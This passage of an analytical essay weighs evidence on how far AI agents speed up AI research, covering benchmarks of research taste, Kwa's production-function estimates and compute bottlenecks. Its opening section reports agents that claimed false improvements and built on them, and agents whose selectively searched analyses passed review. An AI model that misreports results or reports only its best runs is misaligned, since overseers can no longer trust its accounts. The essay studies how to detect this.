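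*Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) shows what agents do with their mistakes. It covers 310 experiments in which agents tried to train a small language model faster and 150 in which they tried to improve a hardware design. The table compares each agent's verdict on an experiment with the actual result, and gives the share of experiments that the agent later extended or modified.

| Agent's verdict | Real improvement, training speed | Real improvement, hardware | Built on later, training speed | Built on later, hardware |
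|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement | 16% | 29% | 91% | 52% |
| No improvement | 1% | 20% | 20% | 60% |

In the training task, when the agents concluded that an experiment hadn't worked, they were nearly always right. Most of their claimed successes were false, yet they built on almost all of them. In the hardware task, one in five of the experiments they dismissed had worked. The training figures come from only eight runs, so they may not be typical.

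Reading the final report is a poor way to catch selective reporting. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), many reports by agents that had searched selectively through possible analyses still passed a methods review. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested an automated detector for systems that report only their best results. The detector caught 32% of cases from the paper alone and 67% when it also had the logs and code, with almost no change in false alarms. An auditor who wants to know how many experiments failed therefore needs the complete record of runs.

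### Credit for changed decisions

A manager might reasonably object that counting negative results would reward researchers for testing hopeless ideas. An idea with a 2% chance of working gives a negative pilot 89% of the time, compared with 69% for the idea in the original example, so a researcher rewarded for negatives would do better to test the hopeless idea. But that pilot is worthless because no result could change the team's decision. Even a positive result would raise the idea's chance of working to only 14%, below the 1 in 6 needed to justify the large run.

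A team should therefore get credit for an experiment when the result changes a decision. Before the experiment, the team would write down what it plans to do without the result and which result would change that plan. The cancelled run would earn 48 rather than the full 100, because the method might have worked. If large successes are rare and very valuable, the deduction from 100 should be larger. For long shots that the team would otherwise drop, it makes more sense to judge the pilots as a batch, by the successes they produced and the resources they used.

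This can be gamed too. A researcher could propose an expensive run that nobody intended to carry out and then take credit for cancelling it, so only runs that already have chips reserved should count. A buggy pilot could also earn credit by changing a decision for the worse. Someone would have to check that the pilot could have detected a real effect, and occasionally retest a rejected method at larger scale to find out how often the team rejects methods that work.

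These checks take time, but a count of successes, though it looks simpler, is just as easy to inflate. Researchers can adopt every ablation that comes out slightly ahead of the baseline and never test it again.

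## Research taste, the skill of choosing experiments

A manager can compare how fast a team builds features with and without AI by giving it similar tickets both times. The fourth premise assumes that the choice of what to work on can be held fixed in research too. But researchers choose what to try next many times within one project, often because of a result from that morning, and AI tools can change those choices as well as the coding. Researchers call the skill of choosing well research taste.

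### A definition that separates choice from execution

Taste sounds impossible to measure, but it has a workable definition. Give two choosers the same budget and the same information, and let each pick a set of experiments. Then

taste = expected value of the chooser's picks / expected value of a reference chooser's picks

A researcher's taste could be measured against that of the team's median researcher, or against a random draw from the team's list of ideas. An experiment's value is how much its result improves what the team does next, so an informative negative result counts too. *You can't skip exploration*, an essay on how research works, similarly describes taste as "a learned feel for value of information".

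The same people have to carry out both sets of experiments. Otherwise a careful engineer with dull ideas could seem to have better taste than a careless one with good ideas.

The definition uses expected value because a single success may be luck. Suppose one researcher's picks succeed 5% of the time and another's 10%, so the second has twice the taste. Even after each has run 160 experiments, there is about a 6% chance that the second will have no more successes than the first. A reputation based on one famous result is therefore weak evidence of taste.

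Product managers also make choices under uncertainty, and Kohavi's figures from Microsoft showed that such choices are often wrong. But a manager deciding whether to add an export button can ask customers what they want, and usually decides before the engineer starts. A company can therefore measure its engineers' speed separately from its managers' judgment. In research, the same person often does both kinds of work, choosing experiments and implementing them, within an hour.

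*TastyBench*, a proposal for measuring research taste in language models, divides it into strategic and tactical taste. Strategic taste is the ability to choose a research direction, such as working on longer contexts. Tactical taste is the ability to choose how to pursue it, such as which part of the positional encoding to remove first. Nearly all measurements so far are of tactical taste.

### Number of experiments times average value

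When the gains from experiments add up, a team's progress is the product of two factors:

progress = number of experiments × average value per experiment

If our team of ten runs 40 experiments a quarter, worth an average of 1 unit of progress each, it makes 40 units of progress. If AI doubles the number of experiments to 80 but their average value falls to 0.5, the team's throughput doubles while its progress stays at 40 units.

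Full cancellation is an extreme case. If the original 40 experiments are as good as before, the average falls to 0.5 only if the additional 40 are worth nothing. It can fall further if the whole list gets worse, for example because researchers who used to think for a week before an expensive test now launch the first five ideas they have.

AI could also raise the average value of an experiment. A researcher using a model with access to the relevant papers may learn that someone has already tried an idea, and a count of experiments would then understate the gain. Either way, the count alone is a poor measure of progress unless the average value stays roughly constant, and there is no particular reason to expect that when the tools change how people choose experiments.

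### More candidates or better tests in drug discovery

The drug industry can already test far more candidates than it once could. During the 1980s and 1990s, new methods let a chemist make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules in a year. Automated screening has cut the cost of testing a library of molecules about tenfold since the mid-1990s. Yet the inflation-adjusted cost of research and development per new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010.

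Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, built a mathematical model to explain how both could be true. In the model, each candidate has a score on some test, such as a laboratory assay, and a true merit that only a later, more definitive test reveals, ultimately the regulator's decision. They call the correlation between score and merit the test's predictive validity. A company that advances only the top 1% of candidates has to screen a hundred for each one it advances, so higher throughput lets it be more selective. Scannell and Bosley then calculated what share of the advanced candidates would succeed.

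Over much of the range studied, raising the correlation by 0.1 improved this share more than screening ten times as many candidates. Screening more candidates helped a lot when the correlation was high, but even several orders of magnitude more barely helped when it was very low.

A simpler calculation under the same assumptions shows why. Suppose the company screens n candidates and picks the one with the best test score. The pick's expected merit, in standard deviations above the average candidate, is the correlation between test score and merit multiplied by the expected highest score among n candidates. That expected highest score is about 2.51 standard deviations above average for 100 candidates and 3.24 for 1,000.

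| Correlation between test and merit | Expected merit, best of 100 | Expected merit, best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 1.30 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.62 |
| 0.9 | 2.26 | 2.92 |

At a correlation of 0.4, screening 1,000 candidates instead of 100 raises the expected merit from 1.00 to 1.30. The company could get the same improvement with 100 candidates by raising the correlation to 0.52.

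Several weak tests are a poor substitute for one good test. In one of Scannell and Bosley's examples, each test passes the top tenth of candidates. A single test with a correlation of 0.9 requires 14 candidates for each true success. Two successive tests with correlations of 0.7 require 33, and three with correlations of 0.6 require 70.

A researcher's taste is itself a test with some predictive validity. Scannell and Bosley include an expert chemist's gut feelings among their examples of such tests. A machine learning team filters ideas first by judgment and then by small training runs. If AI only increases the number of ideas that go through these filters, the gain depends on how well the filters predict what works in the final model.

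Drug companies never measure most of the correlations in the model, so Scannell and Bosley offer falling validity only as a plausible explanation for the industry's rising costs. Their main results assume that scores are normally distributed and successes are rare. Other distributions often gave similar results but sometimes gave different ones. If a few ideas are worth far more than the rest, searching more widely may help more than the table suggests.

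Their model also leaves out learning. The molecules are already in the library, and a failed one doesn't change which molecule is worth testing next. Machine learning researchers invent their candidates as they go, and a surprising failure can lead to the next idea. They can also find out within weeks whether a small-scale result holds in a larger run, whereas clinical trials take years. A machine learning laboratory can therefore measure the validity of its filters and improve them more easily than a drug company can.

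### Taste in the AI Futures Model

Some forecasts of AI progress treat taste as a separate quantity. One is the *AI Futures Model* (2025) from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*. In this model, taste covers setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from their results. The model multiplies taste by experiment throughput to get research effort, much like the two-factor formula above. It gives the median researcher a taste of 1 and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile a taste of 3.7, so 40 experiments chosen by the higher-ranked researcher count as much as 148 chosen by the median researcher.

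In the forecast, AI automates coding before taste. Once AI does all the coding, further gains in coding matter less and less because computing power for experiments limits progress, which then depends increasingly on getting more value from each experiment. The fastest scenarios usually involve what the group calls a "taste-only singularity", in which capabilities double faster and faster through better taste alone. This happens if AI's taste improves faster than good ideas become harder to find.

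AI Futures Project says that only some of the model's parameters are based on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Separating taste from coding is also a modelling choice. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) does not distinguish the two skills, so it forecasts when automation will arrive but not how quickly AI will improve afterwards. If coding and taste are one skill, or always improve together, evidence of better coding is also indirect evidence of better choices of experiments, and relying on the fourth premise causes less error.

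### Next steps in real research sessions

Anthropic has compared its models' choices with those of its researchers. It took sessions from January to March 2026 in which a researcher and Claude were investigating an open-ended problem, such as why a model had scored poorly on a benchmark. In each session, it found a moment when the researcher took an unproductive detour. It showed various Claude models only the work before that moment and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better.

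Anthropic had a judge compare its models' suggestions for the next step with the human's choice at 129 moments when the human was known to have gone wrong. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the human choice 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Anthropic says this isn't a like-for-like comparison. When it repeated the test on 127 moments where the human's next step had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

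If every moment in a session were of one of these two kinds, a model that wins 64% of the time at detours and 20% at other moments would match the human overall only if about two-thirds of the moments were detours. Detours are presumably less common than that in real research. So the comparison doesn't show that Claude chooses better than Anthropic's researchers, but the rise from 51% to 64% is some evidence that the newer model is better at spotting detours.

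The method has two further weaknesses. Nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the judge had to predict where they would have led. A win rate also counts a suggestion that saves an hour the same as one that saves a month. To estimate taste as defined above, Anthropic would have to run both next steps and compare the results.

### Ideas rated before and after execution

The best evidence that execution matters comes from Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea about language models. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24. The researchers didn't know the source of their idea. They spent an average of 103 hours on it and could change details of the experiments but not the core method. Other experts, who also didn't know the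 source, then reviewed the finished projects and scored them from 1 to 10. An earlier study had collected ratings of the same ideas before anyone carried them out.

| Average rating | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
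| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Before execution, the AI's ideas scored clearly higher than the human ideas. After execution, they scored lower on all four measures, and their scores fell significantly more on each. It is less certain that the human ideas were actually better, because none of the differences after execution is statistically significant when each idea gets one average score. Several become significant if each of the 181 reviews counts as a separate data point, but reviews of the same project are not independent.

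Much of the fall came from things the first reviewers couldn't see or hadn't considered. They often assumed that a method would work and rated how exciting that would be. Later reviewers saw the results and noticed weak baselines, poor metrics and high computing costs. Six of the AI ideas proposed studies with human judges, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. Leaving out these six ideas did not change the conclusions.

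Si and colleagues found that experts' ratings of ideas before and after execution were only weakly correlated in most cases. For the AI's ideas, the correlation for excitement was moderately negative. In Scannell and Bosley's terms, expert opinion of these ideas before they were tested had low predictive validity. The ideas all concerned new ways of prompting a language model, and the AI system in the study is now very old, so the scores are weak evidence about the taste of current models. The finding about the human reviewers is harder to dismiss, and a company that measures taste by asking experts to rate proposals should expect the same problem.

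### Forecasting results and matching experts' preferences

Another approach is to test how well a person or model can predict which of two ideas performed better in experiments. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) collected pairs of ideas, such as two methods of jailbreaking a model, along with their benchmark results from published papers. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs, gave it a tool for finding related papers, and tested it on 1,585 pairs published after GPT-4.1's training data ended. It chose the better idea 77% of the time. OpenAI's o3, which had the same search tool but wasn't fine-tuned on the pairs, did no better than chance. On a set of language-processing ideas, the fine-tuned system was right 64.4% of the time and beat 25 human experts by a large margin.

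These accuracies can be translated into predictive validity. If forecasts and results follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, the chance of choosing the better of two random ideas is

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

An accuracy of 64.4% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44, and 77% to about 0.75. With 100 ideas to choose from, the expected merit of the top pick would be 1.1 standard deviations above average at the lower accuracy and 1.9 at the higher. These estimates are optimistic because both ideas in each pair came from published papers, while a working researcher has to choose among many ideas that would never have made it into a paper.

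Later work supports the view that outcomes can teach this skill. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models with only 8 billion parameters outperformed frontier models at the task, and that some of the skill carried over to other fields. But picking the better idea ignores how much better it is, which matters a lot when a few ideas account for much of the value. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) therefore asks five frontier models to predict the score for each of 288 ideas.

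A model could perfectly forecast the results of dull experiments and still be bad at choosing useful ones. *rTaste* (2026) tries to address this by having agents propose experiments of their own that need few resources, on the principle that the outcome of a useful experiment isn't obvious beforehand. Each agent proposes five, forecasts whether each will reach a threshold fixed in advance, and ranks them. On average, about three in five of the larger models' proposals met the study's standard, compared with about one in five for two smaller models. Teams of agents did not propose measurably better experiments than a single agent.

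For research with no agreed outcome to predict, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures whether models share the preferences of AI safety researchers. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. At first, another researcher shared a given preference only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. After the researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs, agreement was 68% on judgments they felt strongly confident about. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals with a clear gap in scores, and Baig and colleagues estimate that human agreement on these pairs is 77%.

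The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. Almost all the others were close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are among the strongest models on general agent benchmarks. This is some evidence against treating coding and taste as one skill, though the margin of error for each model is about 10 percentage points. Part of the failure came from models putting too much weight on how well a proposal answered the question in the prompt. When the researchers removed that question, accuracy on 18 affected pairs rose by 17 points.

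Agreement with experts is also an imperfect goal. Nobody ran the proposals, so the experts could have been wrong, and a model with better taste would lose points wherever it disagreed with them. The experts' initial 53% agreement also raises doubts about whether taste is a human strength, because if two experts choose almost independently, at least one of them can't be choosing very well.

### Whether models can learn taste or work without it

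Anthropic says humans have an advantage "for now" in research taste, which includes judging which problems matter and when an approach is a dead end. It also concedes that more compute and data might not produce a great researcher's judgment. The main argument for a lasting human role is that models have little feedback to learn from, because a choice of direction can take years to prove right or wrong and each researcher makes only a few. Experience also goes out of date as methods change. Kirgis and colleagues' agents chose datasets poorly, which fits this view.

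The opposing view is that taste is one more ability that models lack for a while and then acquire, as happened with explaining jokes. The strongest evidence for this view is the fine-tuning results, in which a few thousand outcomes turned a model that guessed into one that beat experts. But those outcomes came from small, scored experiments, which are easy to collect, so they don't show that a model can learn strategic taste in the same way. The experts' disadvantage may also be smaller in their daily work, where they know far more about their project than a short description contains.

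A more radical position is that laboratories can do without better taste. Anthropic argues that ideas like the Transformer come years apart, most progress in between is incremental, and progress at scale is "mostly a function of tools and resources". Karpathy's autoresearch loop shows how this can work. About 97% of its changes failed, but each test took little compute and measured the loss directly, so the agent could make progress despite poor choices.

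This argument is weaker for research in general. Breakthroughs are rare but can account for much of the progress. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the Transformer alone accounts for 72% of the efficiency gain they could explain. Running more experiments replaces taste only as far as the tests are valid, as in Scannell and Bosley's model, and only while there is enough compute to run them. *TastyBench* treats taste as a multiplier on compute because someone who picks the right experiment learns more from the same chips.

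### A trial that could settle the dispute

The most direct test would compare experiments chosen by an experienced researcher, by a model, and at random from a list of ideas, with the same budget for each. The same agents would run all the experiments, and people who didn't know who chose them would check the best results in a larger model. If taste is a lasting human strength, the researcher should stay ahead as models improve, especially on questions unlike those in the training data. If models can learn taste from outcomes, training on more results should improve their choices, including in fields outside their training data. If quantity can replace taste, random selection should catch up with, say, ten times as many experiments.

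Parts of this test already exist. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts and expresses the result as a compute multiplier. A system that can predict an experiment's outcome can skip it and spend the compute on a less certain one. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) examines whether better forecasts lead to better choices of experiments under a fixed budget, which tests of forecasting alone don't measure.

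A company could also build a trial into its normal work. Whenever a researcher and a model disagreed about which experiment to run next, the team would toss a coin to decide and record the result. It would need about 430 experiments chosen by the researcher and 430 chosen by the model to reliably distinguish a 5% success rate from a 10% one. Our team of ten would take more than five years to run that many, but agents like Karpathy's could do it in a few days for small changes to training code. The same trial would take centuries for choices of research direction, because they come up only a few times a year.

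## Coding speed when thinking time and compute are limited

Faster coding can raise a researcher's overall productivity by a smaller proportion, because coding is only part of the work, and can speed up research progress by less still, because labour is only one input. The fifth premise of the analogy is that labour is the limiting input, in which case progress would speed up in proportion to researchers' productivity.

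### From code output to researcher uplift

Kwa's July 2026 note for METR is the most explicit attempt to calculate the first loss. Kwa starts from the eightfold growth in merged code per person at Anthropic, which his simplest model converted into the uplift of 2.83 for the team of ten.

That model is a production function, a formula that gives an output from the quantities of its inputs. Kwa chose the simplest common one, the Cobb-Douglas function:

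Y = C^β × N^(1−β)

Here Y is research output, C is the quantity of code, N is the quantity of everything else the researcher does, and β is the share of working time that went to coding before AI. If the code grows by a factor of M and the rest stays the same, output grows by

U = M^β

In Kwa's terms, an uplift U of 2.83 means AI is as useful as having every researcher do everything 2.83 times as fast. Hiring 2.83 times as many researchers would probably help less, because some steps have to happen one after another.

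The result depends heavily on β, the share of time researchers spent coding before AI, which Kwa sets at 0.5. The uplift would be 2 if that share were a third and 4 if it were two-thirds. A company using the formula therefore needs to know how its researchers spent their time before they had AI, and few companies will have kept good records of that.

### Why the elasticity hardly matters at eightfold output

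The Cobb-Douglas function has an elasticity of substitution of 1, so researchers who divide their time well keep spending the same share of it on coding, however fast coding becomes. Kwa also uses a more general function with constant elasticity of substitution (CES), in which the elasticity σ can take other values:

Y = [β × C^ρ + (1 − β) × N^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

If the elasticity is low, extra code is of little use without more thinking and analysis, but if it is high, code can replace much of that work. For example, a researcher might test fifty settings automatically instead of reasoning about which three to try.

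When coding gets faster, researchers spend less of their time on it if the elasticity is below 1, so their code output grows less than their coding speed. If the elasticity is above 1, they spend more time on coding and output grows more than speed. The table shows Kwa's results for eight times the code, assuming researchers divide their time to produce the most research.

| Elasticity | Coding speedup required | Share of time spent coding afterwards | Researcher uplift |
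|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

Changing the elasticity has two effects that nearly cancel. At a low elasticity, the additional code is worth less, but researchers must have become extremely fast at coding to produce so much of it, which leaves them more time for everything else. A high elasticity makes the code worth more but implies a smaller coding speedup.

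If we knew only that coding was eight times as fast, the same formulas would give an uplift of 2.2 at an elasticity of 0.5 and 4.5 at an elasticity of 2. Kwa therefore prefers to start from code output rather than coding speedup, because output already reflects how researchers changed their use of time. This supports using a software measure, but only if researchers divide their time sensibly.

The near-perfect cancellation is also partly a coincidence. Close to σ = 1, the effect of the elasticity on the logarithm of the uplift is proportional to

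(ln M)²/2 − ln M

For elasticities near 1, the uplift doesn't depend on the elasticity, to first order, when code output is e², or about 7.4, times its old level, which happens to be close to Anthropic's 8. If code output reached 20 times its old level, the uplift would be about 3.4 at an elasticity of 0.5 and 6.0 at an elasticity of 2. The more code a company produces, the less it can infer about its research from the volume of code unless it also knows the elasticity.

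Kwa uses the table to rule out elasticities below 0.5, because he doubts that researchers code more than 23 times as fast or spend less than 17% of their time coding. The elasticity of 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues fitted to software work would require researchers to code about 270 times as fast and spend 1.5% of their time coding. Perhaps code and thinking replace each other more easily in research than successive stages do in software. But much of the additional code may not be equivalent to the old code, in which case an output of 8 doesn't rule out a low elasticity.

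### Verbose code, barely useful code and poorly spent time

Kwa's first adjustment assumes that AI speeds up important code less than other code. He divides code into low-stakes and high-stakes parts, and assumes that the speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code. For example, if AI makes writing a plotting script 27 times as fast, it makes writing critical training code only 3 times as fast. If low-stakes code took between 30% and 90% of coding time before AI, the uplift falls to between 2.33 and 2.66.

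The uplift could be lower still if AI-written code is more verbose. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers who completed tasks both with and without AI added 1.22 to 2.57 times as many lines per task with it (95% confidence interval). Kwa's central estimate, which he calls sketchy, is 1.83. Dividing the eightfold increase in code by 1.83 leaves about 4.4 times as much real code, which implies an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08.

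Kwa doubts that verbosity explains more than about a factor of two of the increase in code per person at Anthropic. Output was 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, and rose to 5.8 and then 8.0 times that level in the next two quarters. The switch from human to AI code could make code wordier only once, and newer models didn't seem much wordier to him. He concedes that people who no longer have time to read their code might let it grow longer.

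Some of the new code is also barely useful, like the Cadillac tasks that Cunningham and Whitfill described. Kwa's examples from METR include a diagram of all the dependencies between tasks in a project, and redoing a project's entire statistical analysis for one sanity check. He argues that such code must have some value, because an hour that a researcher chooses to spend on it should be worth at least as much as an hour of ordinary coding by hand. AI makes most of these tasks less than 25 times as fast, so code that would have taken an hour by hand should be worth at least 1/25 as much as an hour of ordinary work.

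This lower limit assumes that people choose rationally, and Kwa's last concern is that they may not. Researchers might code with AI because it is fun, convenient or encouraged by company policy, even when thinking about their results would be more useful. Kwa expects this problem to grow as AI becomes more capable, and the effect of verbosity to stay closer to a constant factor.

In the simplest model, uplift is the square root of the real increase in code, so an increase of less than fourfold gives an uplift below 2. Kwa thinks the real increase is probably larger than fourfold and settles on an uplift of about 2.5. Nate Rush, who co-authored METR's 2025 trial, thinks a twofold uplift is plausible but says Kwa relies too much on one metric. Rush suggests that if AI code is 1.5 times as verbose and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5 times, which would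 give an uplift of about 1.6. In a separate July note, METR (2026) also warns that code output is hard to translate into research productivity.

The estimate could also be too low. If AI made the other half of the work 1.3 times as productive as well, an uplift of 2.83 would become 3.22.

An AI company could narrow the disagreement between Kwa and Rush by randomly sampling merged changes from before and after it began coding with AI. Experienced researchers could estimate how short each change could have been, and the company could check whether anyone still used the code a month later. This would take much more work than counting lines, but a few hundred changes might be enough to tell a real 2.5-fold increase from a 6-fold one.

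### From uplift to the pace of progress

For the second step, Kwa uses Greenblatt's formula, with exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. With compute unchanged, the uplift of 2.83 gives a pace of 1.77. Doubling the pace through labour alone requires an uplift of 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5.

These exponents are uncertain. In a blog post for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill use a compute exponent of 0.67, which leaves about 0.33 for labour. They reason that in a competitive market an input's exponent should equal its share of spending, and guess that compute makes up 59% to 75% of research spending. The lower figure matches press reports that OpenAI spent about $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries in 2024.

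Spending is an imperfect guide to the exponents, because companies may buy chips for customers they expect to serve later and may want more researchers than they can recruit and train. The choice of exponent still matters a great deal, as the table shows.

| Researcher uplift | Pace with a labour exponent of 0.55 | Pace with a labour exponent of 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 1.30 | 1.17 |
| 2.5 | 1.66 | 1.36 |
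| 2.83 | 1.77 | 1.41 |
| 3.5 | 1.99 | 1.52 |
| 8 | 3.14 | 2.00 |

An eightfold increase in merged code speeds up progress by 17% under Rush's assumptions with the lower labour exponent, and by 77% under Kwa's simplest model with Greenblatt's exponents.

Growth in compute makes it even harder to infer AI's effect from the models themselves. In one of Kwa's examples, compute grows eightfold over two years while uplift reaches 3.52. Progress becomes 5.1 times as fast, but AI's contribution through labour is only a factor of 2. Crediting the whole acceleration to coding agents would greatly overestimate their effect.

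If our team of ten works 1.77 times as fast, it goes from two recipe changes a quarter to about 3.5. If each of its 40 experiments uses 300 chip-hours, like Hugging Face's ablations, the team needs 12,000 chip-hours a quarter. If it has no spare chips, it has to make the average experiment 77% more valuable or use less compute per experiment. The formula assumes that researchers will manage one or the other, but producing more code doesn't guarantee it.

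### Why one history supports two elasticities

A Cobb-Douglas production function puts no ceiling on what labour can achieve with fixed compute. Whether that is realistic depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate this elasticity from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. If compute becomes cheaper relative to researchers, a company that can easily replace researchers with compute should shift strongly towards compute.

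In their first specification, Whitfill and Wu measured compute by the number of calculations it could perform and obtained an elasticity of 2.58, which means that labour and compute replace each other easily. In their second, they measured it by the number of experiments it could run on models close to the size of the largest ones and obtained −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but zero is well within the estimate's margin of error. An elasticity of zero would mean that additional labour is useless without more experiments.

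Suppose, for example, that the price of compute falls tenfold while the largest models come to need 100 times as much compute. A company now uses 100 times as much research compute as before, with wages and staff numbers unchanged. If compute is measured in calculations, the tenfold fall in price and 100-fold rise in use give an elasticity of 2. The elasticity is 0 if compute is measured in near-frontier experiments, because each experiment costs ten times as much and the company runs exactly as many as before.

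Neither unit is clearly right. Testing a better optimiser on a small model takes the same number of calculations whatever the size of the largest model. But if the team needs to know whether the optimiser will help in the next flagship model, a larger flagship requires a larger test. Methods that help only at scale, like those Gundlach and colleagues identified, make the second unit more relevant.

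Whitfill and Wu prefer the second specification but don't put much weight on it. Public data on research compute were scarce, so Whitfill and Wu estimated it by multiplying each company's training compute by a constant, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This comes close to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, so an elasticity near zero may partly reflect this method. Headcounts included staff outside research, and many of the wages were guesses.

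### Ceilings on progress with fixed compute

*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, examines what happens if AI researchers become extremely numerous and capable while compute stays fixed. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is below 1, there is a ceiling on the pace of progress, however much labour a company adds. Davidson cites estimates from other parts of the economy that imply ceilings between about 2 and 100 times the current pace. An estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing, which Epoch AI had used as an example, implies a ceiling of about 6 times the current pace.

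The table uses the CES formula with equal weights on labour and compute. It compares the pace at Kwa's uplift of 2.83 with the highest pace any amount of labour could achieve.

| Elasticity between labour and compute | Pace at an uplift of 2.83 | Highest possible pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.48 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 1.59 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 1.64 | 32 |
| 1 | 1.68 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 1.82 | no limit |

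At an uplift of 2.83, the elasticity makes only a modest difference unless it is close to zero. It matters far more at larger uplifts. At an uplift of 100, for example, an elasticity of 0.71 gives a pace of 3.9 and an elasticity of 1 gives a pace of 10. Much of the argument about compute bottlenecks concerns uplifts this large, so someone can expect a hard limit eventually and still accept that coding agents speed up research today.

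Davidson thinks the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1. He argues that the estimates from other industries are based on labour changing by perhaps a factor of two, and that nobody has tested the formula over a range of thousands. Those estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Over longer periods, companies can reorganise to make better use of plentiful labour, and economists tend to find higher elasticities. Davidson expects AI researchers to reorganise their work much faster than a factory could.

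Davidson also answers the claim that progress requires near-frontier experiments. Over the previous decade, the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer of these experiments. Davidson argues that if they were a true bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed. This is good evidence against an elasticity of exactly zero, but it is weaker than it looks because, as Gundlach and colleagues showed, measured efficiency can keep rising with compute even when researchers find nothing new.

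A commenter on Davidson's post objected to the formula's assumption that labour and compute are in balance today. Compute for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, while research labour had grown by three or four. If the two were in balance at the start and neither can easily replace the other, labour should have become the scarce input long ago. More labour could then speed up progress a great deal before compute became limiting again. The objection doesn't establish which input is scarce, but it shows that a low elasticity alone can't establish it either.

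### How better labour can stretch compute

Davidson's most practical reply is that research needs experiments, and labour can reduce the compute each experiment uses. Researchers can write more efficient training code, test ideas on smaller models, design experiments that need fewer runs to answer a question, and stop a run once its result is clear. The AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* made similar suggestions, including removing subtle bugs and allocating chips better. They also said that limited compute for large experiments, and the time these take to run, could become bottlenecks.

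Suppose that before AI, bugs spoil eight of our team's 40 experiments, leaving 32 valid results from 12,000 chip-hours. With AI, the team makes three changes:

- Agents test the code before each launch, so bugs no longer spoil any runs.
- Faster training code cuts the compute for a full run by 20%, from 300 chip-hours to 240.
- The team stops half of its runs at the halfway point because they are clearly failing, which brings the average cost down to 180 chip-hours.

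The team now gets about 67 valid results from the same chips, roughly 2.1 times as many as before. If the additional experiments are as good as the old ones, this exceeds the 1.77-fold gain that Greenblatt's formula predicts.

Efficiency improvements are the best argument against treating compute as a fixed limit, and coding agents are well suited to making them. Anthropic's speed test on training code shows how good agents are at one kind, although a developer's own code usually has less waste to remove than the test code.

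But some of the savings have limits. Preventing bugs, for example, saves nothing more once bugs no longer spoil any runs. Early stopping can also reject a method whose benefit appears late in training, and tests on small models can miss methods that help only at scale. Before relying on such shortcuts, the team would have to finish a random sample of the runs it wanted to stop and see how often stopping them would have been a mistake.

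AI labour also uses chips. In October 2026, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of coding agents a day at list prices, and the heaviest tenth used at least $23,000. If an H100 costs $2.50 an hour to rent, $2,400 would cover 960 chip-hours, enough for about three experiments of the size our team runs. OpenAI's own costs are probably well below its list prices, so this overstates how many experiments the agents displace. Still, agents use some hardware that experiments could use, and Kwa's formula for researcher uplift doesn't subtract it.

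### Signs of scarcity at OpenAI

Epoch AI has estimated that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to research and experiments, rather than to the final training runs of released models or to serving customers. This estimate supports both sides of the argument. A company wouldn't use that much compute on experiments unless it considered them very valuable, but better experimental design could also save a lot of that compute.

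An incident in August 2026 gives a more direct indication. OpenAI restricted work on its unreleased model Astra to more secure computing environments. In the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning work it analysed fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decline. OpenAI's researchers evidently had other uses for the chips ready. If labour had been the only scarce input, more of the chips would probably have stood idle. However, moving a planned experiment to a different model may take little effort, and it is impossible to tell from one week's figures whether the replacement work was any good.

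OpenAI also reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level in August since records began in January 2025. Use of coding agents and available compute had both increased, so OpenAI doesn't attribute the growth to either alone. The number of experiments would be the same if agents had only helped researchers use new chips.

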